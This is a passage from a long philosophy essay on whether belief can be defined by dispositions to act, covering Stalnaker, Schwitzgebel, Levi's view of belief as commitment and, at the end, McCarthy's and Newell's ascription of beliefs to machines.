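Stalnaker's definition correctly classifies all three skaters as believing that the ice is thin, although they act quite differently. If the ice were thin, a warning would help someone who wants everyone to live, and a recommendation would help someone who wants her enemy dead. If the ice were thin and the water ankle-deep, skating boldly would risk only wet feet. Marcus's definition can give the same result, because it includes each skater's desires among her circumstances.

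Stalnaker's definition gives the right answer about Olga as long as we assess her beliefs together. The belief that Stalin punishes absentees explains why she gives up her evenings, while the belief that he is kind does not. On Marcus's definition, we have to decide which circumstances count. If we exclude fear, we can ask what Olga would do if she were safe, and she would stay at home. But a defender of the definition must then say which circumstances reveal what a person believes, and it would be circular to answer that they are the ones in which people act on their beliefs.

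Hacker has a similar doubt about the phrase "acting as if". Presumably it doesn't mean that a woman who walks or jumps is acting as if the laws of gravity were true. He suspects that it can only mean acting as if one believed them, in which case a definition of belief that uses the phrase is circular.

Stalnaker avoids this by replacing "as if" with a condition about success, but his condition is easy to meet. Whatever satisfies Olga's desires in the actual world would satisfy them equally well whether the number of stars in the galaxy were even or odd, so she would seem to believe that it is even and also that it is odd. To prevent this, the definition has to cover everything she would do in any possible situation, including those in which the number of stars matters to her. If someone offered her a prize for the right answer, she would say she had no idea, which wouldn't win the prize in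 either case. This answers the objection, but the definition now depends on a vast range of dispositions, most of which nobody will ever observe.

### Creatures that watch the weather

In 1994, Galen Strawson raised an objection that does not depend on what particular people want. He imagined a species of "weather watchers", which have beliefs and desires about the weather but are constitutionally incapable of acting. One of them might see dark clouds, expect rain, hope for sunshine and feel disappointed when the rain comes, but it is never disposed to take shelter. If such a creature is possible, then having a belief doesn't require any disposition to act. Yet both repaired definitions imply that weather watchers have no beliefs.

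A defender of the dispositional account might compare the weather watchers with a woman whose whole body is paralysed. She still has beliefs, and we could say that the paralysis masks her disposition to act on them, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. But the weather watchers never had an ability to act that could be masked. Perhaps they would run for shelter if they had legs, but they would have to change enormously first. That doesn't give them the disposition now, just as wet clay isn't fragile now even though it would be if a potter fired it.

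A defender of the dispositional account does better to ask what makes the weather watcher's state an expectation of rain rather than a wish for rain or a daydream about it. With people, the difference shows largely in what they do. This challenge is serious, but it doesn't show that the case is impossible, because a weather watcher that expects rain will be surprised by sunshine, while one that only wishes for rain will not.

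Stalnaker can't easily give that answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that theories like his and Marcus's allow for dispositions to enter further mental states, such as a disposition to draw a conclusion. But Stalnaker, at least, identifies those further states by how they help explain behaviour, and weather watchers have no behaviour to explain.

Levi and Morgenbesser are in a better position. If "believes" stands for an unspecified condition in Maya that helps to explain why she takes her umbrella, a weather watcher could be in the same condition but unable to act on it. Their law would need a proviso to exclude creatures that can't move, but they had already accepted that it needs a ceteris paribus clause. However, it is hard to see why anyone would apply "believes" to a weather watcher. Levi and Morgenbesser introduced the word to explain actions, so they would have to let it explain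 other responses too, such as surprise.

### Adding causes and inner effects

Functionalism, which also offered a way out of Ryle's circle, makes this change systematically. Functionalists consider what usually produces a mental state and how it affects other mental states, as well as what it leads a person to do. The belief that it is raining, for example, usually comes from seeing rain, hearing about it or inferring it. It also combines with other beliefs, so someone who thinks rain will cancel the match concludes there will be no match.

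This helps explain what is wrong with Olga's supposed belief that Stalin is kind. Her readiness to praise him came from seeing what happened to his critics, not from evidence of his kindness, and it does not lead her to conclude that her arrested brother will get a fair hearing. The weather watchers look more like believers, because clouds produce their expectations, and those expectations produce surprise and disappointment.

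But functionalists such as Sydney Shoemaker avoid circularity by requiring that the finished definition contain no mental words. Weather watchers' states have the physical causes that such a definition needs, but they produce no behaviour. The definition then has less to distinguish those states from one another, and it can't use "surprise" and "disappointment" to do so, because these are mental words that it also has to define. A functionalist can say that weather watchers fill only part of the role of a believer, but then she has to decide how much of the role a creature must fill to have beliefs.

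Reasoning is the most obvious inner effect to include in the definition, because people use what they believe as premises. But Wimmer (2021), in *Belief does not entail a reasoning disposition*, argues that someone can believe something without being disposed to rely on it in reasoning. If he is right, a functionalist can still say that beliefs typically serve as premises, but not that every belief must.

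It is also unclear whether a definition of belief needs to mention causes. The best-known reason for including them comes from Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound from water. Nobody on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. Wayne lives on Earth and has an exact double, Dwayne, on Twin Earth. Many philosophers say that only Wayne has beliefs about water. Since the two men would behave alike, the difference seems to come from what caused their beliefs.

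Eric Schwitzgebel answers in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that Wayne's and Dwayne's dispositions also differ if described in enough detail. Only Wayne is disposed to regard a glass of water as the same stuff he drank as a child. Schwitzgebel also doubts that we always want to distinguish the two men's beliefs. If both were engineers at water-treatment plants and someone secretly swapped them, Wayne's colleagues would have no reason to worry about the project, because Dwayne has the same opinions about treating water. The story therefore supports functionalism less than it first seems to.

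### Matching a pattern

Schwitzgebel sorts the dispositions that people associate with a belief into behavioural, cognitive and felt ones. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, these include going to the fridge when one wants a beer, drawing conclusions from the belief, and feeling surprise if the beer is gone. On his account, having the belief is nothing more than matching this pattern of dispositions well enough. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and some count for more than others.

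This lets him answer each of the earlier objections. Olga doesn't match the pattern for believing that Stalin is benevolent, because she never privately agrees that he is, and the news of another arrest doesn't surprise her. The skater who gives no warning has an excuse, since he wants people to fall in. Weather watchers have an excuse because they can't act, and they have the feelings and thoughts of a believer.

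Excuses need limits, or we could ascribe any belief to anyone and explain away whatever they did. Schwitzgebel imagines a man, Joe, who tells a thirsty guest that he has no beer. If Joe is stingy, or if admitting he has beer would set off a bomb, the denial doesn't count against his believing there is beer in the fridge. He is otherwise like any believer, and will behave like one again once the guest leaves or someone removes the bomb. If he has no such reason and has understood the question, he probably doesn't realise the beer is there. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could separate good excuses from bad ones in advance. He points out that scientific generalisations have the same problem. For example, a river erodes the outer bank of a bend only if the river isn't frozen, the bank is soft enough, and so on.

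Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini question whether the felt dispositions are needed. They know of no argument from Schwitzgebel that his account explains more than an account with only behavioural and cognitive dispositions, which could answer many of the same objections. They also imagine that an advanced alien species contacts us. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs without knowing whether they felt anything. Schwitzgebel can agree that such aliens match most of the pattern. But if they have no feelings, on his account they seem to be only borderline believers, which is an odd result if they can explain their physics to us.

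### The professor who professes equality

Schwitzgebel's account allows for cases in between believing and not believing, because people can match a pattern partly. For example, he has been gradually forgetting the telephone number of an apartment he left. At first he could recite it easily, and later he needed a prompt. He expects that one day he will only be able to pick it out from a list, and that eventually he won't manage even that. The belief doesn't clearly disappear at any point. The change isn't simply a drop in credence, because he may be certain of the number with the right prompt and have no idea without it.

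Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* gives a more troubling example. Juliet is a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She sincerely concludes that all races are equally intelligent, and she will argue for this vehemently. But when she looks at a new class, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a good point than when a white student does, and this affects her grading. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent than she does for a white applicant. She may know all this about herself and try to change.

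Schwitzgebel applies other philosophers' conclusions about similar people to the question of what Juliet believes, though he warns that some of those philosophers might not accept this extension of their views.

| | Does she believe the races are equally intelligent? | Does she believe they are not? |
|---|---|---|
| **Aaron Zimmerman, Tamar Gendler** | Yes | No |
| **David Hunter** | No | Yes |
| **Darrell Rowbottom** | At some times | At other times |
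| **Brie Gertler** | Yes | Yes |
| **Schwitzgebel** | Not fully | Not fully |

Gendler argues that beliefs respond to evidence, whereas Juliet's reactions are habits that don't. She calls such responses "aliefs". Schwitzgebel replies that habits respond to evidence more than this suggests. Someone who starts parking in a new place may turn towards it after work without thinking. Ashby Plant and colleagues reported in 2009 that a standard measure of implicit prejudice against black people fell sharply with long exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. Sincere opinions can also be stubborn. Juliet's belief in equality may owe as much to her politics as to the research, and she might be slow to give it up if the research changed.

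Hunter concludes that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent, and he compares her to a smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't. His view reflects how she treats her students, which is what matters most to them. But it leaves out what she concludes when she thinks carefully. On his view, she would also have to say "I believe that black people are less intelligent, but that belief is false", which is hard to make sense of.

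Rowbottom's approach resembles the view that Leo, who dreads spiders until he meets one, keeps losing one belief and gaining another. Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet shows a problem with this view. He asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about racial equality. Her two attitudes can also occur together, as when she agrees with a black student's essay on racial equality and gives it too low a mark. Gertler's verdict that she both believes in racial equality and believes the opposite allows for this, but it is not very informative unless we specify in which respects she believes each.

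Schwitzgebel recommends describing Juliet's dispositions and leaving it there, since he thinks a full description leaves no further question about what she *really* believes. He compares her with a computer that is stable except just after it has printed something. We should tell a friend who wants to print a dissertation that it isn't stable, but we can tell a child who wants to play games on a plane that it is. Similarly, we can say that Juliet believes in equality if the question is which side she will take in a debate, and that she doesn't if a black student is wondering whether to take her course.

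His description of Juliet is more accurate than any plain yes or no, but it is less satisfying as a theory of belief because it lets whoever is describing her choose which respects matter. The philosopher Curry argues that, to remain tenable as theories that don't concern inner workings, dispositional theories must make beliefs depend on the models people use to interpret one another.

Levi and Morgenbesser would disagree with Schwitzgebel about when to stop inquiring into Juliet's case. In a critical review of dispositional theories, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) define them as holding that believing something is just having certain dispositions. This fits Schwitzgebel's view, but on the place-holder account there is a further question about what underlies Juliet's divided behaviour. The division is evidence that what she says and what she does depend on different conditions. Schwitzgebel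 also welcomes research into why her dispositions divide, but he doesn't think the results could show that one side was her real belief all along.

### Umbrellas and judgements

Koziolek (2020), in *Belief as the Power to Judge*, thinks dispositional theories went wrong before any of these repairs. On the simple theory, believing it is going to rain is being disposed to carry an umbrella. When critics pointed out that some people who expect rain wear raincoats and others don't mind getting wet, dispositional theorists added more dispositions. Koziolek objects that the list of dispositions always ends in "and so on", so it never specifies what the belief is.

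The simple theory's mistake, he argues, is to treat carrying an umbrella as the exercise of the belief, when it is an effect of that exercise. Similarly, when a glass of milk breaks, the breaking is the exercise of its fragility. The milk running over the table and the cat jumping off are effects of the breaking. Fragility is not a disposition to spill milk and frighten cats, so the fact that some broken glasses are empty is no reason to deny that it is a disposition.

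According to Koziolek, a belief can be exercised in only one way, by judging that the thing is so. To explain judging, he imagines answering emails while a poisonous spider climbs the wall in front of him. It is in full view, and he could recognise it, but he is too busy to notice. Then the spider moves, and he realises it is there. That realisation is a judgement. In making it he acquires the belief, which he exercises again when he later infers that he is in danger. What he does next depends on how the judgement combines with his desires and his other judgements.

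This view explains the cases of pretence, thin ice and the weather watchers. Olga never judges that Stalin is benevolent, however many rallies she attends. The skaters all judge that the ice is thin, but they act differently because they want different things. A weather watcher can judge that it will rain without being able to move.

Koziolek's theory is closer to Hume's than it may seem, but it replaces the disposition to have a lively thought with a power to make a judgement. He explains the judgement by its role in gaining knowledge rather than by its force or vividness. He also has to distinguish people who already have the power from those who would acquire it on the spot. Before the spider moves, the person in the example is in a position to judge that it is there but doesn't yet believe it. It is hard to say what that person lacks then without saying that it is the belief.

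His criticism barely weakens Levi and Morgenbesser's account, because they never defined a belief by the acts it produces. They could even count judging as another response that the unspecified condition helps to explain.

### Is belief a disposition at all?

Hacker thinks belief is not a disposition. In the ordinary sense, a person's dispositions are traits of temperament, personality or health, such as being irritable, tactful or prone to colds, which last for some time and show themselves regularly. A glass can be fragile and never break, but a man who never gets irritated doesn't have an irritable disposition. A belief doesn't have to last or show itself, since someone may read a piece of gossip, believe it for a minute and forget it without it ever affecting what she does. Beliefs also explain actions differently, because saying that a man shouted because he is irritable explains the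 shout by his character, while saying that he shouted because he believed the house was on fire gives his reason for shouting.

A dispositional theorist can reply that philosophers use "disposition" more broadly, to cover anything a person would do in suitable conditions. Hacker considers this reply and says that it reverses the order of explanation. Someone is liable to take an umbrella because she believes it will rain, so her belief can't consist in that liability. This is a good objection to Marcus and Schwitzgebel, who hold that a belief is nothing more than the dispositions. It doesn't apply to Levi and Morgenbesser, who would agree that Maya is ready to take her umbrella because of her belief, just as a glass is ready to break because of its structure.

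Two of his other arguments also affect them. One is about how people answer questions about their own beliefs. A woman who wants to know whether she is irritable has to think about how she has behaved, but if someone asks whether she believes it will rain, she thinks about the clouds and the forecast. This is a problem for Price, who held that people have to infer their own beliefs from evidence about themselves. It is also a problem for the place-holder account, because thinking about the weather seems a strange way to discover an unspecified condition in oneself.

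The other argument is about contradiction. Olga could sensibly tell someone she trusts, "I tend to act as if Stalin were benevolent, but he isn't." It would be a kind of contradiction for her to say, "I believe that Stalin is benevolent, but he isn't." A believer is right or wrong depending on how things are, but merely having a tendency doesn't make anyone right or wrong. Replacing the tendency with the condition that underlies it doesn't help, since Maya could say without contradicting herself that she was in whatever condition makes people take umbrellas but that it wasn't going to rain. Hacker notes that people often say "I believe" to take a stand on how things are, and describing what goes on inside a person doesn't do that.

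## Why did Levi later tie belief to commitment?

Levi's later account of belief gives a central place to the stand a believer takes on how things are, which Hacker found missing from dispositions. In Levi's view, a person who believes something is committed to it, and her dispositions to speak and act are ways of living up to that commitment. He reached this view by studying inquiry. He wanted to know when people are justified in changing their minds, and it is hard to ask whether a change in a mere disposition is justified.

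### Hypnosis and inquiry

Suppose Vera and Carl both used to be afraid of flying. Now they say that it is safe, board planes calmly and tell their friends not to worry. Vera changed her mind by studying accident records, whereas Carl acquired his new reactions from a hypnotist, without considering whether flying was safe. Engel points out that if a belief were only a disposition, changing one's beliefs through hypnosis, indoctrination or drill would be no different from changing them through inquiry.

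A dispositional theorist can answer that they now have the same belief and differ only in how they got it, just as different processes can make two glasses equally fragile. But unlike a glass's becoming fragile, Vera's change of mind can be justified or unjustified. Olsson (2006) explains the difficulty in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*. If coming to believe something is just a way of responding to stimulation, as Quine held, then believers don't have enough control over the change to be held accountable for it.

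A second difficulty is that dispositions alone don't explain why someone who denies a logical consequence of her beliefs is wrong by her own standards. A student who accepts the axioms of arithmetic isn't disposed to assert every theorem that follows from them, since some proofs are too long for anyone to find. Yet denying one of those theorems would contradict the axioms she accepts.

### Bill, Joe and Sue

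Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, gives a simpler example. Jones fully believes that Bill is Joe's father. He says so when asked, and he includes Joe when he invites all of Bill's children to a party. Then he learns that Joe is married to Sue. It follows that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, but Jones doesn't realise this until later.

| | What Jones is committed to | What he is disposed to say |
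|---|---|---|
| **At first** | Bill is Joe's father | Bill is Joe's father |
| **When he learns of the marriage** | Also that Joe is married to Sue, and that Bill is Sue's father-in-law | Also that Joe is married to Sue |
| **When he works out the rest** | Nothing new | Also that Bill is Sue's father-in-law |

On Braithwaite's formula, when Jones learns of the marriage he doesn't yet believe that Bill is Sue's father-in-law. If he wanted to seat Sue next to her father-in-law, he wouldn't know to put her beside Bill. He acquires that belief only when he works it out. The formula therefore treats learning of the marriage and working out the relationship alike, since Jones gains a belief each time.

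For Levi, the first change is a change of commitment, and Jones needs a good reason for it, such as the word of someone reliable. The second is a change of performance. Jones needs no more evidence about the family, because he is only fulfilling a commitment he already had. A dispositional theorist could say that Jones was disposed to give the right answer all along, since he would have worked it out if someone had asked. That may be true of a simple question about fathers-in-law, but Jones would not work out a theorem with a very long proof just because someone asked him about it.

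Levi distinguishes three senses in which Jones may believe that Bill is Joe's father:

1. Jones is committed to having the dispositions that go with this belief.
2. He has some of those dispositions.
3. He manifests them, for example by answering a question or by thinking to himself that Bill is Joe's father.

The dispositional thesis describes belief in the second sense, and Hume's theory is closest to the third. Before Jones works out that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, he believes it only in the first sense.

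People fail to fulfil their commitments because they forget things, can't calculate well enough or are upset. Levi held that they still have those commitments, and are obliged to try to do better. Hinzen, in *The mind we do not change*, compares this with a promise, which is still a promise after it is broken. This lets Levi keep a very demanding standard of rationality without claiming that anyone meets it. He refused to lower the standard to what people can manage, because some situations would be too complex and stressful for people to meet any standard, and we would keep weakening it until nothing interesting was left.

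The distinction between commitment and performance also gives hypnosis a proper use. Suppose Carl had concluded from the accident records that flying was safe, but still couldn't bring himself to board a plane. The hypnotist would then have improved his performance without changing his commitment. Levi could similarly say that Juliet, the professor who argues for racial equality but underrates her black students, is committed to equality but performs badly. This identifies her grading as the failure, which a list of her dispositions doesn't do. But it assumes that her considered judgement determines her commitments, and someone who thinks her treatment of students reveals her real belief would reject that.

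Olsson doubts that the distinction answers Quine. Levi's theory would bear on actual inquiry only if undertaking to believe something made people more likely to believe it. Quine would presumably deny that it does, so Levi can't assume it in an argument against him. The assumption is reasonable for someone like Jones, who usually draws such conclusions once he accepts the premises. It also doesn't mean that people can believe whatever they like. As Engel stresses, an inquirer controls her beliefs by checking and revising them, but the evidence constrains her.

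### What is settled and what is only probable

The commitments in Levi's theory are mainly commitments to full belief, which means taking something as settled. Tamminga (2003), in *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology*, explains how Levi represents them. He collects everything a person is committed to fully believing in a set of sentences, K, which includes all the logical consequences of its members. He then defines what is possible from that person's point of view:

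*h is seriously possible for a person if and only if h is consistent with K.*

If someone fully believes that h, the falsehood of h is not a serious possibility for her. A woman crossing a road fully believes that the surface will bear her weight. The road could, logically, turn to liquid, but she leaves this out of her deliberation rather than giving it a tiny probability and weighing it against the benefit of crossing. Her credences cover only what she still treats as possible, such as whether the bus on the other side will be late.

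This suggests an answer to the question Jeffrey's view raised, of what belief adds to a high probability. Before someone can divide her credence among possibilities, she needs to have settled which possibilities there are. Levi also had a rule for when to settle a question that the evidence leaves open. Suppose a historian is certain that a letter dates from the 1760s, the 1770s or the 1780s. Under the rule, she compares her credence in each decade, Q, with the value of the information she would gain by rejecting that decade, M:

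*Reject h if and only if Q(h) < q × M(h).*

The values of M add up to 1, so if rejecting each decade would be equally informative, M is 1/3 for each. The number q, which is above 0 and at most 1, represents how much risk of error she will accept for the sake of information. Suppose her credences are 0.93 for the 1760s, 0.05 for the 1770s and 0.02 for the 1780s. If q is 0.3, she rejects any decade with a credence below 0.1. That leaves only the 1760s, so she fully believes that the letter dates from then, and her credence rises to 1. If she is more cautious and q is 0.09, she rejects only the 1780s, and her credence in the 1760s rises to about 0.95.

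The price of the letter doesn't appear in this rule. Levi thought that the same principles of rational choice govern science and practical life, but that science has its own goals, such as gaining information and avoiding error. So he still held, as he and Morgenbesser had argued against Braithwaite, that what a person stands to gain or lose by acting shouldn't decide what she infers.

But Levi also held that people should use a single standard of serious possibility in theory and in practice. Once the historian fully believes that the letter dates from the 1760s, she should be willing to bet any amount on it, since she sees no serious possibility of losing. So Ann, who refused the large bet on her noon train, did not fully believe that it left at noon. Similarly, a researcher who fully believed that a vaccine was free of virus couldn't hesitate to give it to children for fear of the virus.

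Olsson reports an objection by Mark Kaplan, who argues that practical stakes can affect whether a person knows something. Levi could tell the historian to choose a smaller q when a mistake would be serious, but then practical stakes would influence what she ought to believe after all. If he keeps them out, he has to accept that many things people say they believe, like Ann's noon departure, are only very probable for them.

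### Gärdenfors's proposal

In a 1987 review of one of Levi's books, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors suggested a simpler relation between full belief and credence than Levi's. Levi had divided a person's state of mind into what she fully believes and a *confirmational commitment*, a rule that gives the credences she should have for each state of full belief she might be in. For example, Maya's rule might give rain a credence of 0.9 if she fully believes that the barometer is falling, and 0.3 if she fully believes that it is steady.

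Gärdenfors proposed going in the other direction, from credences to full beliefs. On his account, a person fully believes a proposition if and only if they give it a credence of 1. He complained that Levi hadn't made clear what else full belief requires, and concluded that it requires nothing else.

Levi agreed that a full belief must have a credence of 1, but denied that this is enough. In one of his examples, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The probability that the first *n* tosses all land tails is (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as *n* grows, so the probability that the game will end is 1. Yet the game might go on for ever. A player who treats this as a serious possibility does not fully believe that the game will end, even though she is almost certain that it will. She does fully believe that the game will either end or go on for ever, which also has a probability of 1, because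 she does not treat its falsehood as a serious possibility.

In Levi's other example, Gärdenfors's proposal leads to a contradiction. A statistician wants to estimate an average that could be any real number. She divides the number line into stretches of equal length and treats the average as equally likely to be in each. There are infinitely many stretches, so each must have a probability of 0, because any larger number would make the total exceed 1. On Gärdenfors's proposal, she then fully believes of each stretch that the average isn't there, but she also fully believes that it is in one of them.

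Gärdenfors could avoid the contradiction by forbidding her to spread her credence in this way. Levi thought spreading it this way was generally a bad idea, but saw no reason to forbid it in all circumstances, and the coin example doesn't depend on it. Gärdenfors could also allow that full beliefs might be false. He would then need another name for what people treat as settled, which is what Levi meant by "full belief".

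Levi conceded that we can work out what a person fully believes from her credences if we treat conditional probabilities as basic, as did de Finetti, the statistician whom Jeffrey quoted. A player can then have a credence about what will happen *if* the coin never lands heads, even though that condition has a probability of 0. A proposition is seriously possible when credences conditional on it are defined. This approach handles Levi's examples, but Gärdenfors didn't propose it.

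Levi still preferred to distinguish full belief from credence, because he thought full beliefs are true or false and credences are neither. Olsson quotes his argument. Suppose having a credence of 0.4 in rain meant fully believing that the objective probability of rain is 0.4. A forecaster is certain that this probability is either 0.4 or 0.6, and thinks the two equally likely. Her credence in rain is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, so she would have to believe that the objective probability is 0.5, which she has ruled out. The argument shows that a credence isn't a belief about objective probability, though it might still be accurate or inaccurate in some other way.

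If Levi is right, people risk adding a false belief when they add a full belief, but not when they change a credence. He therefore wanted a theory that lets us study the two changes separately. Gärdenfors worried that such a theory would exclude a method of Jeffrey's, in which experience changes a person's credences directly. For example, after a hazy glimpse of a car, a man might raise his credence that it was red to 0.85 without fully believing anything new.

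Levi replied that his theory can describe this as a change in the man's confirmational commitment while his full beliefs stay the same. He still disapproved of the method, because the man can't examine whether the change was justified unless he knows what in his experience led to it. If he does know, he can add this information to his full beliefs and adjust his credences by his existing rule.

### Certain today, corrected tomorrow

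If people are certain of everything they fully believe, we need to explain how they could have a reason to change their minds. In the 1960s Levi was a fallibilist, who held that any of our beliefs about the world might be false. He later wrote that he had avoided the problem then only "by remaining in a fog of confusion". By 1971 he had decided that a person can be certain that her present beliefs are true and still recognise that she may later have good reason to give some of them up.

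One argument for fallibilism is that past scientists were certain of many things that turned out to be false, so we are probably wrong about many things too. Levi replied that we rely on our present beliefs when we judge that earlier scientists were wrong. If those beliefs are doubtful, so is the evidence from history. A fallibilist could answer that only some of our present beliefs are doubtful, but she would then need a reason to trust the ones she uses in her argument.

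Levi recognised two reasons for giving up a full belief. The first is that people sometimes acquire beliefs that contradict the ones they have. For example, a man is sure there is milk in the fridge, but looks and finds none. He routinely accepts what he sees, so he comes to believe there is no milk without deliberating. His beliefs are now inconsistent and can't guide him. He can stop trusting his eyes, stop believing that there was milk, or suspend judgement about both. A review of *Knowledge and Inquiry*, a volume of essays on Levi, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that his account of justified change doesn't address whether perception is reliable.

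The second reason is to give a rival theory a fair hearing. A physicist may be certain of her theory but impressed by a rival that explains results hers can't. Levi thought she could be justified in suspending judgement between them while she investigates. This is harder to understand, because she is certain the rival is false. From her point of view, she is giving up a truth and may later replace it with a falsehood.

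Levi answered that inquirers should try to avoid error only in the next change they make. Suspending judgement doesn't add a false belief, so it carries no risk of error, and it may eventually lead to a more informative theory. He contrasted this with Peirce's hope that inquiry will arrive at the complete truth in the end. If the physicist shared that hope and was certain of her theory, she could never justify giving it up, since she might not get it back.

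But it seems odd to care about avoiding error at the next step and not at the one after. We could instead conclude that the physicist was never certain. If her credence in her theory is 0.999, she has an obvious reason to test its rival. Levi could reply that she must take something as settled to run the test, such as how her instruments work, and that she may later have a reason to question that too. That reply works if a surprising result leads her to question her instruments, but if she questions them only to be fair to a rival theory, the same difficulty arises.

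### Knowledge from the believer's standpoint

Levi wrote in 1976 that from a person's own point of view there is no relevant difference between what she knows and what she fully believes. Tamminga compares this with a 1952 example from Norman Malcolm. Some friends are planning a walk in a gorge, and one of them says he knows there will be water in it, because he saw plenty there that morning. His friends will say that he knew if they find water, and that he only believed it if the gorge is dry. His evidence and confidence are the same in both cases, so he couldn't have told whether he knew or only believed by examining his own mind.

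Other people can think that one of a person's full beliefs is false, and so deny that it is knowledge. But Levi didn't think that a belief must also come from the right kind of source or rest on secure foundations to count as knowledge. In *Truth, fallibility and the growth of knowledge*, Levi (1983) remarked that our interesting beliefs are "born on the wrong side of the blanket". He thought people need to justify changing their beliefs, but not the beliefs they already have.

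This has the uncomfortable consequence that if the hypnotist got Carl to treat the safety of flying as settled, and flying is safe, then Carl knows that it is safe just as Vera does. Olsson defends asking where beliefs come from by pointing to the social side of knowledge. For instance, a nervous passenger deciding whether to trust Carl or Vera has good reason to ask how each of them reached their view.

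Levi's later chapter *Knowledge as True Belief* allows for this by separating two uses of the word "knowledge". People use it to approve of sources of information, and also to mark the full beliefs they value. Levi thought we shouldn't expect one definition to cover both uses. He could therefore tell the passenger to trust Vera because her source is better, while still counting Carl's true belief as knowledge. This will not satisfy someone who thinks Carl merely got lucky.

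### Can a commitment also be a disposition?

Engel thinks the dispositional account of belief is compatible with Levi's view of belief as commitment. In his view, many of our beliefs are tacit dispositions, while others are reflective and form the basis of our commitments. But nobody attends to their commitments all the time, so reflective beliefs can also become dispositions, of a rational kind.

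Levi wrote in 1999 that when Jones commits himself to believing that Bill is Joe's father, he commits himself to having certain dispositions, and that these dispositions "constitute" fully believing it. According to Hinzen, Levi also thought that a commitment without any performance would be empty.

Levi differs from Engel about how the two are related. Engel associates commitments with beliefs that people have reflected on, but for Levi, Jones is committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law before the thought has occurred to him. Levi's three senses are ways of having the same belief, rather than different kinds of belief. He also rejected Carnap's view that the rule by which a person revises her credences is a permanent disposition of a mature inquirer. Levi's version of this rule, the confirmational commitment, is "not a disposition at all". Someone who fulfilled the commitment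 perfectly would have the corresponding disposition as a result of fulfilling it.

In their 1964 article, Levi and Morgenbesser treated "believes" as a place-holder in explanations of what people do. But by 1999 Levi thought that models based on beliefs and desires explain behaviour rather badly, because they describe how people would act if they were fully rational. He compared a state of full belief to an equilibrium in economics or thermodynamics. People never quite reach it, but they can use it to see how they should improve.

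The place-holder account can still apply to Jones's dispositions, since something in him explains why he answers as he does, and psychologists may one day describe it. But it can't apply to his commitments, because no discovery about his brain could replace the statement that he is committed to a conclusion, just as no discovery about ink could replace the statement that he has signed a contract. Hinzen complains that Levi's later view leaves unclear how to explain human action, and he would rather study the rational mind as part of nature. Levi could reply that he and Morgenbesser had already left that task to the scientists who find out what the place-holders stand for.

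## How can an artificial agent's beliefs be defined by what it would do?

Levi and Morgenbesser treated "believes" as a place-holder because nobody could specify the conditions in people that it stood for. A machine's designers may know exactly how it works, so it isn't obvious why they should need the word. Computer scientists have nevertheless ascribed beliefs to machines for decades, and several have tried to define when it is correct to do so.

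### A thermostat with three beliefs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defended ascribing beliefs to machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that it is legitimate to say a machine believes something when this conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

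He argued that ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even when its complete listing is available. In principle, anyone could predict what the program will do by simulating it, but the simulation may be a billion times too slow, and people usually can't observe what state the program is in. No finite number of simulations establishes a general claim about its behaviour either. A programmer can also often find a fault by asking which false belief the program has, and then reading only enough of the listing to see how that belief arose.

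McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. He ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. The thermostat has no beliefs about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heating is on.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. But the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, however they measure temperature. By Levi and Morgenbesser's test, "believes that the room is too cold" is a place-holder when it is used by a householder who wants to know what goes on inside the thermostat, but not when it is used by the engineer who built it. McCarthy similarly thought that ascribing beliefs to a thing is most useful when people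 know little about its structure.

If someone cuts the wires between the thermostat and the furnace, the heating will not come on however cold the room gets. McCarthy still wanted to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so helps whoever makes the repair. The cut wires mask the thermostat's disposition to turn on the heating, as packing masks the fragility of a glass.

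McCarthy objected to defining belief as a disposition because one mental quality can stop another from affecting behaviour, as when a man thinks his colleague is thick-headed but is too polite to say so. He also imagined a strict behaviourist trying to work out how a computer functions. The behaviourist would make no progress by defining each feature by what the computer does, and would do better to guess at a whole structure, with a memory and an arithmetic unit, and test its predictions.

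McCarthy instead proposed standards for judging a complete set of belief ascriptions. Let *B(s, p)* mean that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. Under a good *B*, the machine believes some of the obvious consequences of its beliefs, and its beliefs are fairly consistent. They should change in response to what the machine observes, infers or is told, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. A good *B* also ascribes no more beliefs than are needed to account for behaviour, so it ascribes none to a stone, which has no behaviour to account for. If several versions of *B* meet these standards, the machine believes only what is common to all of them. McCarthy expected serious conflicts between them to be rare, just as a long coded message rarely has two different solutions.

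Behaviour provides only some of these standards, so this is not a version of Braithwaite's formula. It is closer to Levi and Morgenbesser's view that a belief is a state that helps explain behaviour without being defined by it. McCarthy cites Ryle and Carnap, but not Levi and Morgenbesser. Unlike Levi and Morgenbesser, he thinks people would still need the word "believes" even if they had a complete description of the machine.

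### Newell's knowledge level

Engineers can describe a computer at the level of its circuits, the logical operations the circuits carry out, or the symbols its programs manipulate. In 1982 the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed another level above these, which he called the knowledge level. It includes only the agent's goals, the actions open to it and what it knows. We predict what the agent will do by assuming that if it knows one of its actions will achieve one of its goals, it will choose that action. Newell called this assumption the principle of rationality, and he took an agent's knowledge to be whatever we must ascribe to it for its behaviour to follow from the principle.

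Newell's proposal is close to the dispositional thesis that Levi and Morgenbesser criticised, and it allows an agent to "know" things that are false. Newell related it to the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommended predicting some systems by treating them as rational.

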